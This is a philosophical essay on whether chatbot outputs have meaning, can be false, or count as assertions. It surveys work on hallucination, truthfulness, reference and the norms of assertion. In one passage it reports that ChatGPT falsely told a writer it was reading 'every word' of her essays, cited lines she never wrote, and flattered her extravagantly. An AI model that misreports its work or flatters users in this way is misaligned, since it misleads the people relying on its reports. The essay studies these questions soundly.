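# Whether language model outputs can be true or false, and how often they are wrong

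## What it takes for a statement to be true, asserted or believed

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have adapted for conversation. When people ask them factual questions, they reply with sentences that look like statements of fact, and some of those sentences are false. Philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence means anything, whether anybody has asserted it, and whether the program holds anything like a belief about it. Computer scientists try to measure how often these errors occur, and their results depend heavily on what they decide to count.

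On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). GPT-5, the model then behind ChatGPT, replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match, and described it as a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained by saying "I don't know" or asking where the letters came from.

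### Three questions about one false answer

Claude's answer seems to express a false proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. It is true or false, and sentences in different languages can express the same one. Claude's sentence looks truth-apt, meaning that it can be true or false, unlike a question or a command. On its face, it is about how people most often use four letters, and they do not use them that way. The part about the stock exchange is a little trickier. J. L. Austin, the founder of the general theory of speech acts, thought that "The present King of France is bald" misfires because there is no such king. If the fund does not exist, someone who agrees with Austin could say the same of a sentence about where it trades.

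We can ask whether anyone asserted a statement that a language model produced, and whether anything in the system believes it. To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true, and other people can normally hold the speaker to account for doing so.

Whether a statement is false, whether someone asserts it and whether anyone believes it are questions that can have different answers. If a misprinted timetable lists the last train at 23:40 when it leaves at 22:40, the timetable expresses a false proposition. The railway has arguably asserted it, since stranded passengers can fairly complain, but nobody at the railway believed it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry, an actor on stage says "I'm in the biology department." This is false of the actor, who neither believes nor asserts it, and the audience has no grounds for complaint. A liar asserts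 something she disbelieves, though it may happen to be true if she has her facts wrong. Only in an ordinary honest mistake is the statement false, asserted and believed.

A parrot that squawks "the kettle's on" in an empty kitchen asserts nothing and has no beliefs about kettles. It is less clear whether the parrot has expressed a proposition. The words have a meaning in English, but the bird may only have made a noise that resembles them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, imagine ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. They argue that the ants are not even saying anything, because the ants do not intend to produce speech.

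Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of an utterance from its assertoric force. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. Those words have the same content as in a weather report, but they lack assertoric force.

Even the claim that a machine's output expresses a proposition needs an argument. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can point to the arithmetic inside the network, which does not help her, and to the fact that programmers trained it to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same network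 might have ended up guessing people's favourite films. Lucie's question also applies to a chatbot's output, even though that output is in English and so seems to have a meaning already.

### Base models and post-training

Several of the arguments turn on how a chatbot comes to produce a sentence, so the mechanics matter.

Developers begin by training a model on an enormous collection of text, with the sole task of predicting how each passage continues. The result is a base model. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every "token", which may be a fragment of a word). The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in light of the words before it:

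p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

This procedure never compares the sentence with the world, though the model may still learn about the world from it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 only if it has learned long multiplication. But the model also has to predict the next words when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A base model may well continue with a date, because dates follow such words, even if his birthday appears nowhere in its training text.

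A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer gives it a transcript of a helpful assistant talking with a user, adds a new question, and lets it write the assistant's next line. In 2021 a group at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. The model was still only predicting text, but the transcript made helpful text the most likely continuation.

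Post-training goes further and changes the model itself. Developers run the model on dialogues and adjust its parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more probable, and inaccurate or harmful ones less probable. Ideally, this would eliminate fabrications like those about PGGB, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate* that post-training does not fully succeed.

Post-training matters to the question about assertion because it may change what the output is for. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that something can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of telling people how things are. They think base models don't meet this condition, but models fine-tuned for correctness may. So the same words about PGGB could be a mere continuation when they come from a base model and closer to a report when they come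 from a chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn also require that others can sanction the speaker, and they think today's chatbots don't meet that condition.

It also complicates the question about belief. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think of a language model as something like an author, and of the Assistant that users talk to as one of its characters. They had a base model continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job too. It makes sense to talk about what Linda believes, but attributing beliefs to the program that wrote her is, they say, more fraught. The PGGB example therefore has two possible believers, the network and the character. The Assistant might believe that PGGB is an investment fund, roughly as Linda believes David will help her, while the network has no comparable belief. Marks and colleagues are unsure how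 complete this picture is, and in particular whether anything besides the character has goals.

Some evidence suggests that post-training does not create the Assistant character from scratch. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* identified a pattern of internal activity associated with playing the Assistant, and found very similar patterns in models before and after post-training. In the base models, the pattern was already associated with human types such as therapists, consultants and coaches. This makes the internal difference between base and post-trained models less clear. It is less of a problem for Butlin and Viebahn's argument, which concerns what the outputs are for.

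### What asserting consists in

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main accounts of assertion. Most of the debate about chatbots draws on three ideas.

On one account, to assert something is to express a belief in it. Liars assert things they don't believe, so defenders of the account weaken it. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish require only that the speaker intend the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think the speaker believes what she says. Max Black and Donald Davidson held that the speaker represents herself as believing it.

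The best evidence for some link of this kind is a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The oddity disappears when someone merely reads the sentence aloud, which suggests that it comes from the act of asserting and not from the words.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models are sensitive to whether a speaker is asserting something. They told twelve models about a speaker, Robin, who says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether what Robin says makes sense. In one version, Robin is sincerely making a statement. In another, a teacher has told her to read out the line on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Reading aloud raised acceptance of Robin's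 sentence by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned step by step first, and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, acceptance changed by 6 and 15 points respectively. The models' judgements therefore depended on whether Robin was asserting that the gate was closed.

Zheng and colleagues also asked each model what it could say in a given state of evidence and belief and, separately, what state a speaker must be in to say a given thing. The two sets of answers were inconsistent, which they should not have been if the models judged Robin by reasoning about what a speaker in her position would say. Some of the models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. They seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. A model like that can be a decent judge of other people's assertions, but this is little evidence of whether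 it makes assertions itself.

On another view, which Marsili calls influential in *The definition of assertion*, to assert something is to take on a commitment. For C. S. Peirce, someone who asserts a proposition becomes liable to penalties if it turns out false. For Robert Brandom, the speaker has to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, and hearers may rely on it in making claims of their own. This view fits the timetable, because a railway can be answerable to its passengers without believing anything. With a chatbot, it is much less clear who has taken on the commitment.

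The remaining idea is that assertion is the speech act governed by a particular rule. Timothy Williamson proposed that speakers must assert only what they know. Others think the rule requires only truth, or justification, or belief. Suppose you tell a friend, with good reason, that you have a cat at home, but thieves have just taken it. You have broken the knowledge and truth rules, though perhaps excusably, and kept the justification rule. Experiments on what ordinary people find acceptable have had conflicting results, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the latest ones favour justification.

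On this last account an assertion that breaks the rule is still an assertion, so the PGGB answers can be assertions even though they are false. But the rule may not apply to a chatbot at all, just as the rules of chess don't apply to a cat that walks across the board. In a 1973 passage that Williams and Bayne quote, Bernard Williams wanted heavy scare quotes around a machine's "assertions", because he thought our concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes.

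### Truthfulness and honesty

One way to make progress without settling all this is to separate two standards that people tend to run together. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. They add a third term, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are true. For every sentence S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
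- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that is honest but deluded can sincerely state something false. A truthful system need not be honest by these definitions, although Evans and colleagues expect that in practice a fully truthful one almost always would be. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher, Stella, whose statement would count as truthful but not honest. Stella firmly believes in creationism but tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she knows the evidence supports it.

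Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, partly because an evaluator can check a statement against the facts without first working out what it is for a machine to believe something. They say a good method of ascribing beliefs should identify beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. They thought it unclear whether the systems of 2021 had any such beliefs. They also worry that if training rewards a system for saying something false and penalises it for saying what it doesn't believe, the easiest way for it to satisfy both incentives may be to come to believe the falsehood.

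Because no system can avoid every error, they propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The PGGB answers may well be examples. A lie in the ordinary sense is an intentional falsehood that the speaker disbelieves, but they count an AI system's false statement as a lie if it has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for its truth, whatever the system believes. The invented acronyms are probably not lies even in this sense, because it is hard to see whom they benefit.

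Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, object that this notion of honesty requires too little. They borrow a case in which John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary believes what she says, so she passes the test for honesty, but she has plainly been dishonest with John.

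On their own account, an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate with them in what they are doing together. They distinguish trust from mere reliance, and conclude that honesty applies only to systems that are appropriately treated as persons. If chatbots are not such systems, they are neither honest nor dishonest. The objection seems right about Mary, but Evans and colleagues can accommodate her case, because they also want systems to avoid misleading truths, though they think that goal is too vague to serve as a first standard. The objection does not affect truthfulness in their narrow sense, and the PGGB answers fail that standard whatever honesty turns out to be.

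### Hallucination and confabulation

Answers like those about PGGB are usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. This definition excludes a garbled string of letters, which is not plausible, and a false sentence in a short story that the user asked for, which is not presented as fact. Williams and Bayne observe that researchers who worry about hallucination already assume that some outputs present things as facts and others do not. That is a distinction of force, so the term looks purely technical but involves part of the question about assertion.

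Williams and Bayne also remark that "confabulating" would be the better word, and the medical meanings of the two terms suggest why. A patient who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, while one who confabulates fills a gap in memory with invented material, fluently and without intending to deceive. Filling a gap is a fair description of what a chatbot does when it makes up what four letters stand for, and it is not misperceiving anything. Even Kalai and colleagues, who use "hallucination" throughout, write at one point of "confabulated acronyms".

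But comparing chatbots to patients who confabulate assumes that chatbots believe what they say, as those patients generally do. Anyone who doubts that chatbots believe things may prefer Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", which means speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

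## The view that model outputs have no meaning and so cannot be false

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a chatbot's answers do not express propositions. If they are right, those answers are neither true nor false, because an answer must express a proposition to be either. Their first premise is that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. Their second is that language models cannot have those intentions.

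### Why meaning might need intentions

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sporting equipment, so her sentence could express either of two propositions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her intention determines which one it expresses. To show this, they imagine that Sita believes a mammal is stuck there, while everyone else can see that the object is sporting equipment and assumes she means that. They think most people would still judge that she said something false, which is only possible if she was talking about a mammal.

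They give similar examples without ambiguous words. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. If the speaker's intentions determine what is meant in these cases too, nothing determines it when a model without intentions produces the same sentences.

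That still leaves sentences that are neither ambiguous nor sensitive to context, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Marks and sounds get their meaning only from conventions, and because conventions are arbitrary, the same string would mean something else in infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but in Britain it may be about a car. Something has to determine which conventions apply to an utterance, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's attitudes can do this. Speakers still can't mean whatever they like. For example, Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

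Few people think about conventions while they talk, and small children cannot. The premise therefore requires only implicit attitudes, which show up in behaviour even if the speaker cannot put them into words. Sita has one concept for the mammal and another for the sporting equipment. She implicitly intends to talk about the mammal in the sense that a thought containing the first concept explains why she spoke.

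### Why models might lack them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models fail to meet even this low standard because of how models process text. A program first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. It chooses the tokens for efficiency, so they often don't match words or other units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same number in both senses. The network then works on lists of numbers, called vectors, and the same kind of network can also work on images, brain scans or proteins. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in the vectors indicates that they represent language. They also argue that, because models are trained to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has are about which tokens tend to follow which.

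They contrast this with asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers where the F train stops, and her answer expresses what she remembers. She may choose among several wordings, but they all express the same proposition. A model picks each token partly at random from candidates that may have no meaning in common, and it may give an incompatible answer the next time.

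One step in this argument looks wrong. "Bat" enters the network as the same vector every time, but a mechanism called attention then brings in information from the surrounding words, which the network uses to compute a new vector. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, illustrate this with the ambiguous word "racket". Training pushes its vector in one direction when it appears near "serve" and "fault", and in another when it appears near "din" and "banging", because this improves the predictions. They cite experiments that found strong evidence that models encode fine-grained word senses, so a network can distinguish the two meanings of "bat".

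Hattiangadi and Schoubye's fallback argument is that however well a network separates two patterns of numbers, the patterns could still stand for anything. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same parameters and give the same outputs. So nothing inside the model determines which of the two languages it is using. This is a better argument, but it refutes only those who think the meaning must come from inside the model. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea raises a more general worry about the second premise, which is that describing people purely in terms of neurons would also leave out their intentions, even though they have them.

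### Learning truths from meaningless strings

People learn things from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning. Sita would automatically read an accidental ant trail like Williams and Bayne's as a sentence, though she would agree when pressed that it has no meaning. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think chatbot users do the same.

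Pretending that outputs have meaning is often useful. Suppose someone asks "Are there any mammals that can fly?" and the chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On this view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the output, but the reader takes it to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. Readers who interpret outputs in the way most likely to teach them something will often form true beliefs. They have not learned from testimony, since nobody has testified, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open what justifies their beliefs instead.

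Lederman and Mahowald (2024) suggest that model outputs might derive meaning from the training text, much as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning even though the photocopier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the photocopy has meaning because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, and that an inaccurate enough copy would have none. This is a fair objection to the analogy, because when a model produces a new sentence, there is no author whose intentions it could preserve.

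### The older argument from grounding

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a different argument in 2020. As Koch recounts in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), they imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might learn to use "coconut" exactly as those people do, but Bender and Koller argue that it still would not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts. They think a model that learns only from text is in the same position. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can get meaning from anything besides more symbols.

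Many chatbots now learn from images as well as text, which helps connect the word "coconut" to coconuts but doesn't help with the name "Aristotle". People can talk about Aristotle even though nobody alive has had contact with him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, so they base their argument on intentions instead of contact.

The octopus argument is also about what the octopus knows, and it needs a further step to show anything about what the octopus's words mean. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), finds a similar gap in a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". In that paper, Bender and others infer that a text has no meaning because there is no communicative intent behind it. Green separates speaker meaning, which is what someone is trying to get across, from linguistic meaning, which is what the words conventionally mean, and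 a text can have linguistic meaning without speaker meaning.

### How a name keeps its reference

Koch uses a case modelled on Saul Kripke's work to argue against an older theory, on which a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Martha lives on a remote island and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her "Barack Obama was not born in the United States". When she repeats this to others, she says something false about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is untrue and she couldn't recognise him.

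Kripke's causal theory explains how she can do this. Obama's family gave him the name, other people picked it up from them, and it passed from speaker to speaker until it reached Martha. Her use of the name refers to Obama because that chain leads back to him. Theories like this are called externalist because they make reference depend partly on facts the speaker may know nothing about. But Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name with the same reference as the person she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

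Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, so they seem to fail this condition. He replies that Martha needs the intention only when she first learns the name, to tie her future use of it to other people's past use. After that, she can keep using the name without forming a particular intention each time, as long as she doesn't decide to use it differently. A model that can't form intentions can't make that decision. Koch argues that training provides the initial tie for a model, because developers build models to continue using words as the training texts use them. He extends the argument to words such as "gold", "tiger" and "money", which people can introduce by pointing to examples and then pass on like names.

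Cappelen and Dever remove more of the mind from the theory. They want to strip existing externalist theories of whatever merely reflects how humans happen to communicate. One such theory is Gareth Evans's, on which a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. In Cappelen and Dever's version, a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. In the case of Lucie's credit score, they start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about risk because of the program's causal history.

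Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an object cannot be the source of a model's information if the model encodes nothing about it. Millions of people are named Muhammad, and if a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's vector for "Muhammad", the model will refer to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. This example again assumes one fixed vector per name, so it is weaker for models whose vectors change with context. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that externalists have to say which causal relations establish reference, since causal relations are everywhere and most effects do not represent their causes. Koch at least offers an answer, which is that the training process must preserve an existing practice of using the name.

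Green agrees with Koch's conclusion but calls this way of reaching it "needlessly controversial". He doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as their training texts, since a person can call a beach ball red because she sees it. The causal theory also explains little about words that don't name anything, such as "if" and "every". Green relies instead on J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. If Green says "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, he has still said something true or false. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would not form words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green thinks that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

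In a reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch says his claim was about what developers build models to do, and did not require models to work like people. He also argues that phatic acts themselves need intentions, since someone who coughs and happens to make a sound just like "go" has not uttered the word. And if Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody he has never heard of turns out to have it, he has not referred to that person, even though his grammar was correct. This example seems decisive against the view that grammatical competence fully explains how names refer. It is a weaker objection to Green's conclusion, because the names in a chatbot's output usually do have a history of use.

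### The June 2026 reply

Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

- What chatbots output is meaningful.
- An utterance is meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind it.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. In more recent work, Cappelen and Dever reject the third and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent that can make assertions. Stone and Stojnić accept the first and third but reject the second, for humans as well as for machines.

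Stone and Stojnić begin with a reason to think that model outputs express propositions. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word", and it cited lines that she had never written. The obvious complaint is that these statements were false, which assumes that they express propositions. Stone and Stojnić admit that a sceptic could restate the complaint in terms of what readers are likely to infer, but they find this cumbersome and think it leads towards the conclusion that all meaning depends on the interpreter.

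Their main argument is based on human mistakes. Dr. X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six. He points at Room 9, looks at his watch and says "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The doctor's words had a meaning, though not the one he intended.

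Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Stone and Stojnić observe that this sentence is false, not meaningless, even though the speaker never intended to use the word "rats". In a trivia contest, the speaker would lose the point even if everyone could tell it was a slip.

On this account, an utterance is the word "rats" because of the process that produced it. Psychologists who study speech think of a speaker's vocabulary as a network of linked items. A concept activates the word for it and, more weakly, related words, and sometimes the speaker selects the wrong one. The selected item is the word the speaker has uttered. It counts as a particular word of English because a chain of earlier speakers connects it to the occasion when somebody coined it. A wave that leaves marks like "Spain" on a beach hasn't produced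 a word, because it didn't select anything from a vocabulary. A language model learns its items from text that people wrote, and selects among them when it generates a sentence.

When Sita says "bat", she intends to talk about an animal and also selects the word for the animal. Either fact explains why she said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye appeal to the intention, and Stone and Stojnić can appeal to the selection. In the slip, however, the speaker intends "cats" but selects "rats", and we judge whether the statement is true by the word selected. This looks like strong evidence against the claim that a word's meaning depends on a specific intention to use it.

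Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the person who slips at least intends to speak English, and that a chatbot lacks even that intention. Stone and Stojnić compare the chatbot to a chess program, which does not intentionally follow the rules but still makes moves in chess because its designers made it act in accordance with them. The designers' intentions may be what makes its outputs count as moves. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, accepts a similar explanation for language models. He denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but thinks its outputs can be true or false through a reference that derives from design. A chatbot's developers intend it to produce English, even though they choose none of its sentences. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, likewise thinks that words can be meaningful because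 they depend on a language that already exists, whether or not the system producing them has a mind.

Pronouns are the harder part of the case. Stone and Stojnić consider the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even when the speaker obviously means Thatcher. If the speaker's intentions determined what pronouns refer to, the sentence should sound fine. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of the language determine the reference by making some candidates more prominent than others. But they allow that a sentence can have two structures, each giving the pronoun a different reference, and the sentence about Maya's glasses may be an example. Something must then determine which structure the speaker produced, and they say less about what would do so in a chatbot.

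They call meaning "a low bar". An output can have meaning without coming from a mind, and the chatbot that produces it may not mean anything by it. An output can also be true and still be unacceptable. They think ChatGPT's extravagant flattery of Guinzburg's essays would be manipulative even if ChatGPT could judge prose and did find the essays stunning.

### A wrong date for a real treaty

Suppose a chatbot outputs "Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1529." They signed that treaty in 1494 and a different one, the Treaty of Zaragoza, in 1529. The error may come from conflating the two.

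Hattiangadi and Schoubye must say that this output is not false and only has a natural interpretation on which it would be false. Researchers could still count such outputs, so published error rates would stay the same but need a new description. More awkwardly, a pupil who copies the sentence into an essay writes a falsehood, though the same words on her screen were not one. The view must also explain what constrains the pretence. If readers may choose whichever interpretation they would learn most from, they could take "1529" to mean 1494, and there would be no errors left. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that readers are pretending to hear from a competent speaker of English, for whom "1529" means 1529. But then the conventions of English explain why the output counts as wrong, and it is unclear why an intention is also needed.

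The grounding argument is hard to apply to any treaty this old, because historians also know it only through texts. Defenders of the argument can reply that historians have seen other documents and signatures, which ground their words. But if this indirect contact is enough, defenders need to explain why a model's indirect contact through its training text is not.

According to Koch, the name refers to the treaty itself by way of the training text, so the output gets that treaty's date wrong, much as Martha is wrong about Obama. He has to defend his claim about what training preserves, and he also needs an account of the words in the sentence that are neither names nor terms for kinds of thing. Cappelen and Dever's principle usually leads to the same conclusion. But if most of the information that a model associated with "Treaty of Tordesillas" came from the treaty signed at Zaragoza, their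 principle would imply that the name referred to that treaty and that the output was true. This would take an enormous muddle in the training data, but it is odd that such a muddle could make the output true.

Stone and Stojnić can treat the output like the slip about rats. Whatever went wrong inside the network, it selected those words, and they form a false sentence in English. The drawback is that falsehoods become very easy to produce. Stone and Stojnić accept that even a mindless program that stitched together passages from a library could produce them.

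Externalists must also explain which word the network selected when a name has more than one bearer. "The Treaty of Paris dates from 1763" is true of the treaty that ended the Seven Years' War and false of the one that ended the American War of Independence twenty years later. If a chatbot outputs this sentence with no context, Hattiangadi and Schoubye will say there is no fact about which treaty it concerns. Green allows that this can happen, as with a bare "Aristotle" that could be the philosopher or the shipping magnate, and points out that people are sometimes ambiguous without realising it. On Stone and Stojnić's account, the answer depends on the network's internal state, and someone would have to examine that state to find it. But a question about when Britain recognised American independence makes clear which treaty is at issue, so a chatbot that answers "1763" has given a false answer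 on any of the externalist accounts.

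## The view that outputs have meaning but assert nothing

If the externalists are right, a chatbot that dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1529 has produced a false sentence, but it doesn't follow that anyone has claimed the sentence is true. A sound engineer who reads the same sentence into a microphone to check the levels also produces a false sentence without claiming anything about the treaty. Several philosophers think that chatbot outputs are always like this. In their view, the words have their usual meanings and can be wrong, but nobody has put them forward as true. They disagree about what the outputs lack that assertions have.

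### Beliefs, other minds and rules

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) explains why Bernard Williams wanted scare quotes around a machine's "assertions". Williams held that a speaker can assert something sincerely only if she could have chosen to assert it insincerely, and that choosing requires a will. A speaking clock that gives the right time isn't being honest, because it couldn't have chosen to lie.

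Williams and Bayne hold that asserting requires a capacity to believe or disbelieve what one's words express, rather than actual belief, since liars make assertions too. They add that it arguably also requires a capacity to form intentions. Unlike Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from missing intentions, theirs concludes only that the outputs assert nothing, so Stone and Stojnić could accept it without changing their account of meaning. The strength of Williams and Bayne's argument depends partly on empirical evidence about whether models have anything like beliefs.

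A more demanding objection is that asserting something requires representing what other people think. On Paul Grice's account, a woman who tells a friend that the shop is shut intends him to believe that it is shut, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention. If she merely left the shop's closing notice where he would find it, he might end up with the same belief, but she wouldn't have told him anything. Robert Stalnaker's account requires speakers to keep track of what everyone in the conversation already takes for granted. A chatbot that cannot represent what its users think would not meet the requirements of either account.

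Williams and Bayne reported in 2024 that models' ability to reason about other minds looked brittle at best in detailed tests. Those models are now old, and the objection weakens if newer ones do better. The objection may also set too high a standard even for people, who often talk without working out what their listeners believe.

Another objection, the objection from norms, is that the rules of assertion may not apply to chatbots. Whether they do depends on what makes a rule apply to someone. If a speaker has to understand the rule, or intend to commit to it, then this objection adds little to the worries about what chatbots understand, believe and intend.

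### Sanctions and credibility

Butlin and Viebahn's version doesn't fail in this way. They argue that an entity can assert only if the agents it interacts with can sanction it for breaking the rules. They think fine-tuned chatbots may already meet their other requirement, that outputs have a descriptive function, so their argument depends on the sanction requirement.

The sanction they have in mind is a loss of credibility. If a colleague twice gives you the wrong time for a meeting, you stop relying on her, and she will probably mind. Butlin and Viebahn find three conditions in cases like this:

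- The people who deal with the speaker keep track of how credible she is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

They think people do keep track of chatbots, noticing how often a given chatbot gets things right and whether it contradicts itself. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this, because developers use human raters' assessments of credibility to shape responses in post-training. The claim about sensitivity seems a little generous, because the raters are not the people who later ask about treaties, and the network usually doesn't change when one of those people stops trusting the chatbot.

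Butlin and Viebahn think that even a chatbot that responded to every user's loss of trust might not assert anything. They imagine a thermometer whose users keep track of its accuracy and press a button when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Yet it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button sanctions it. They conclude that a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. Recalibration isn't bad for the thermometer, because the thermometer has no interests.

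Butlin and Viebahn don't fully explain what it takes to have interests, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. In their paper, which the journal had accepted by April 2024, they saw little reason to think that existing chatbots met either condition. A chatbot that did meet one of them might be able to make assertions, even if it worked in much the same way as today's.

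The thermometer is a weaker example than it looks, because it differs from a person in many ways besides having no interests. It has only one kind of output, and it can't defend a reading or take one back. Any of these differences could explain why we don't think of it as asserting. A better test would be a speaker who is ordinary except that he has nothing to lose by being wrong. A dying man who tells his nurse where he hid the money comes close, and he has plainly asserted something.

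Butlin and Viebahn could answer that their requirement is about the general capacity to be sanctioned, which he still has. That is reasonable, but they would still need to explain why the capacity matters so much when the sanction itself can be missing.

### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also concludes that chatbots can't assert, but he thinks that arguments from missing beliefs and intentions are too easy to evade. An airport announcement gives passengers the same information whether an employee or a computer makes it, and they seem to learn from it in the same way. Someone who is impressed by this can give up the word "assertion" and say that the computer makes "quasi-assertions", which do the same job. The critic has then won only an argument about a word. Almotahari therefore looks for a difference in how the knowledge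 gets across. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have what he calls discursive respect for the person she is talking to.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. Only someone who can be a cooperative speaker is able to do that.
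6. So present-day language models can't assert.

Almotahari takes this notion of respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, for whom respecting something means giving it proper weight in deciding what to do, and acting accordingly. A boxer can respect an opponent's left hook in this sense without admiring it. Someone has discursive respect if she gives proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation. If he asks a question, she will normally try to give a relevant, informative and true answer.

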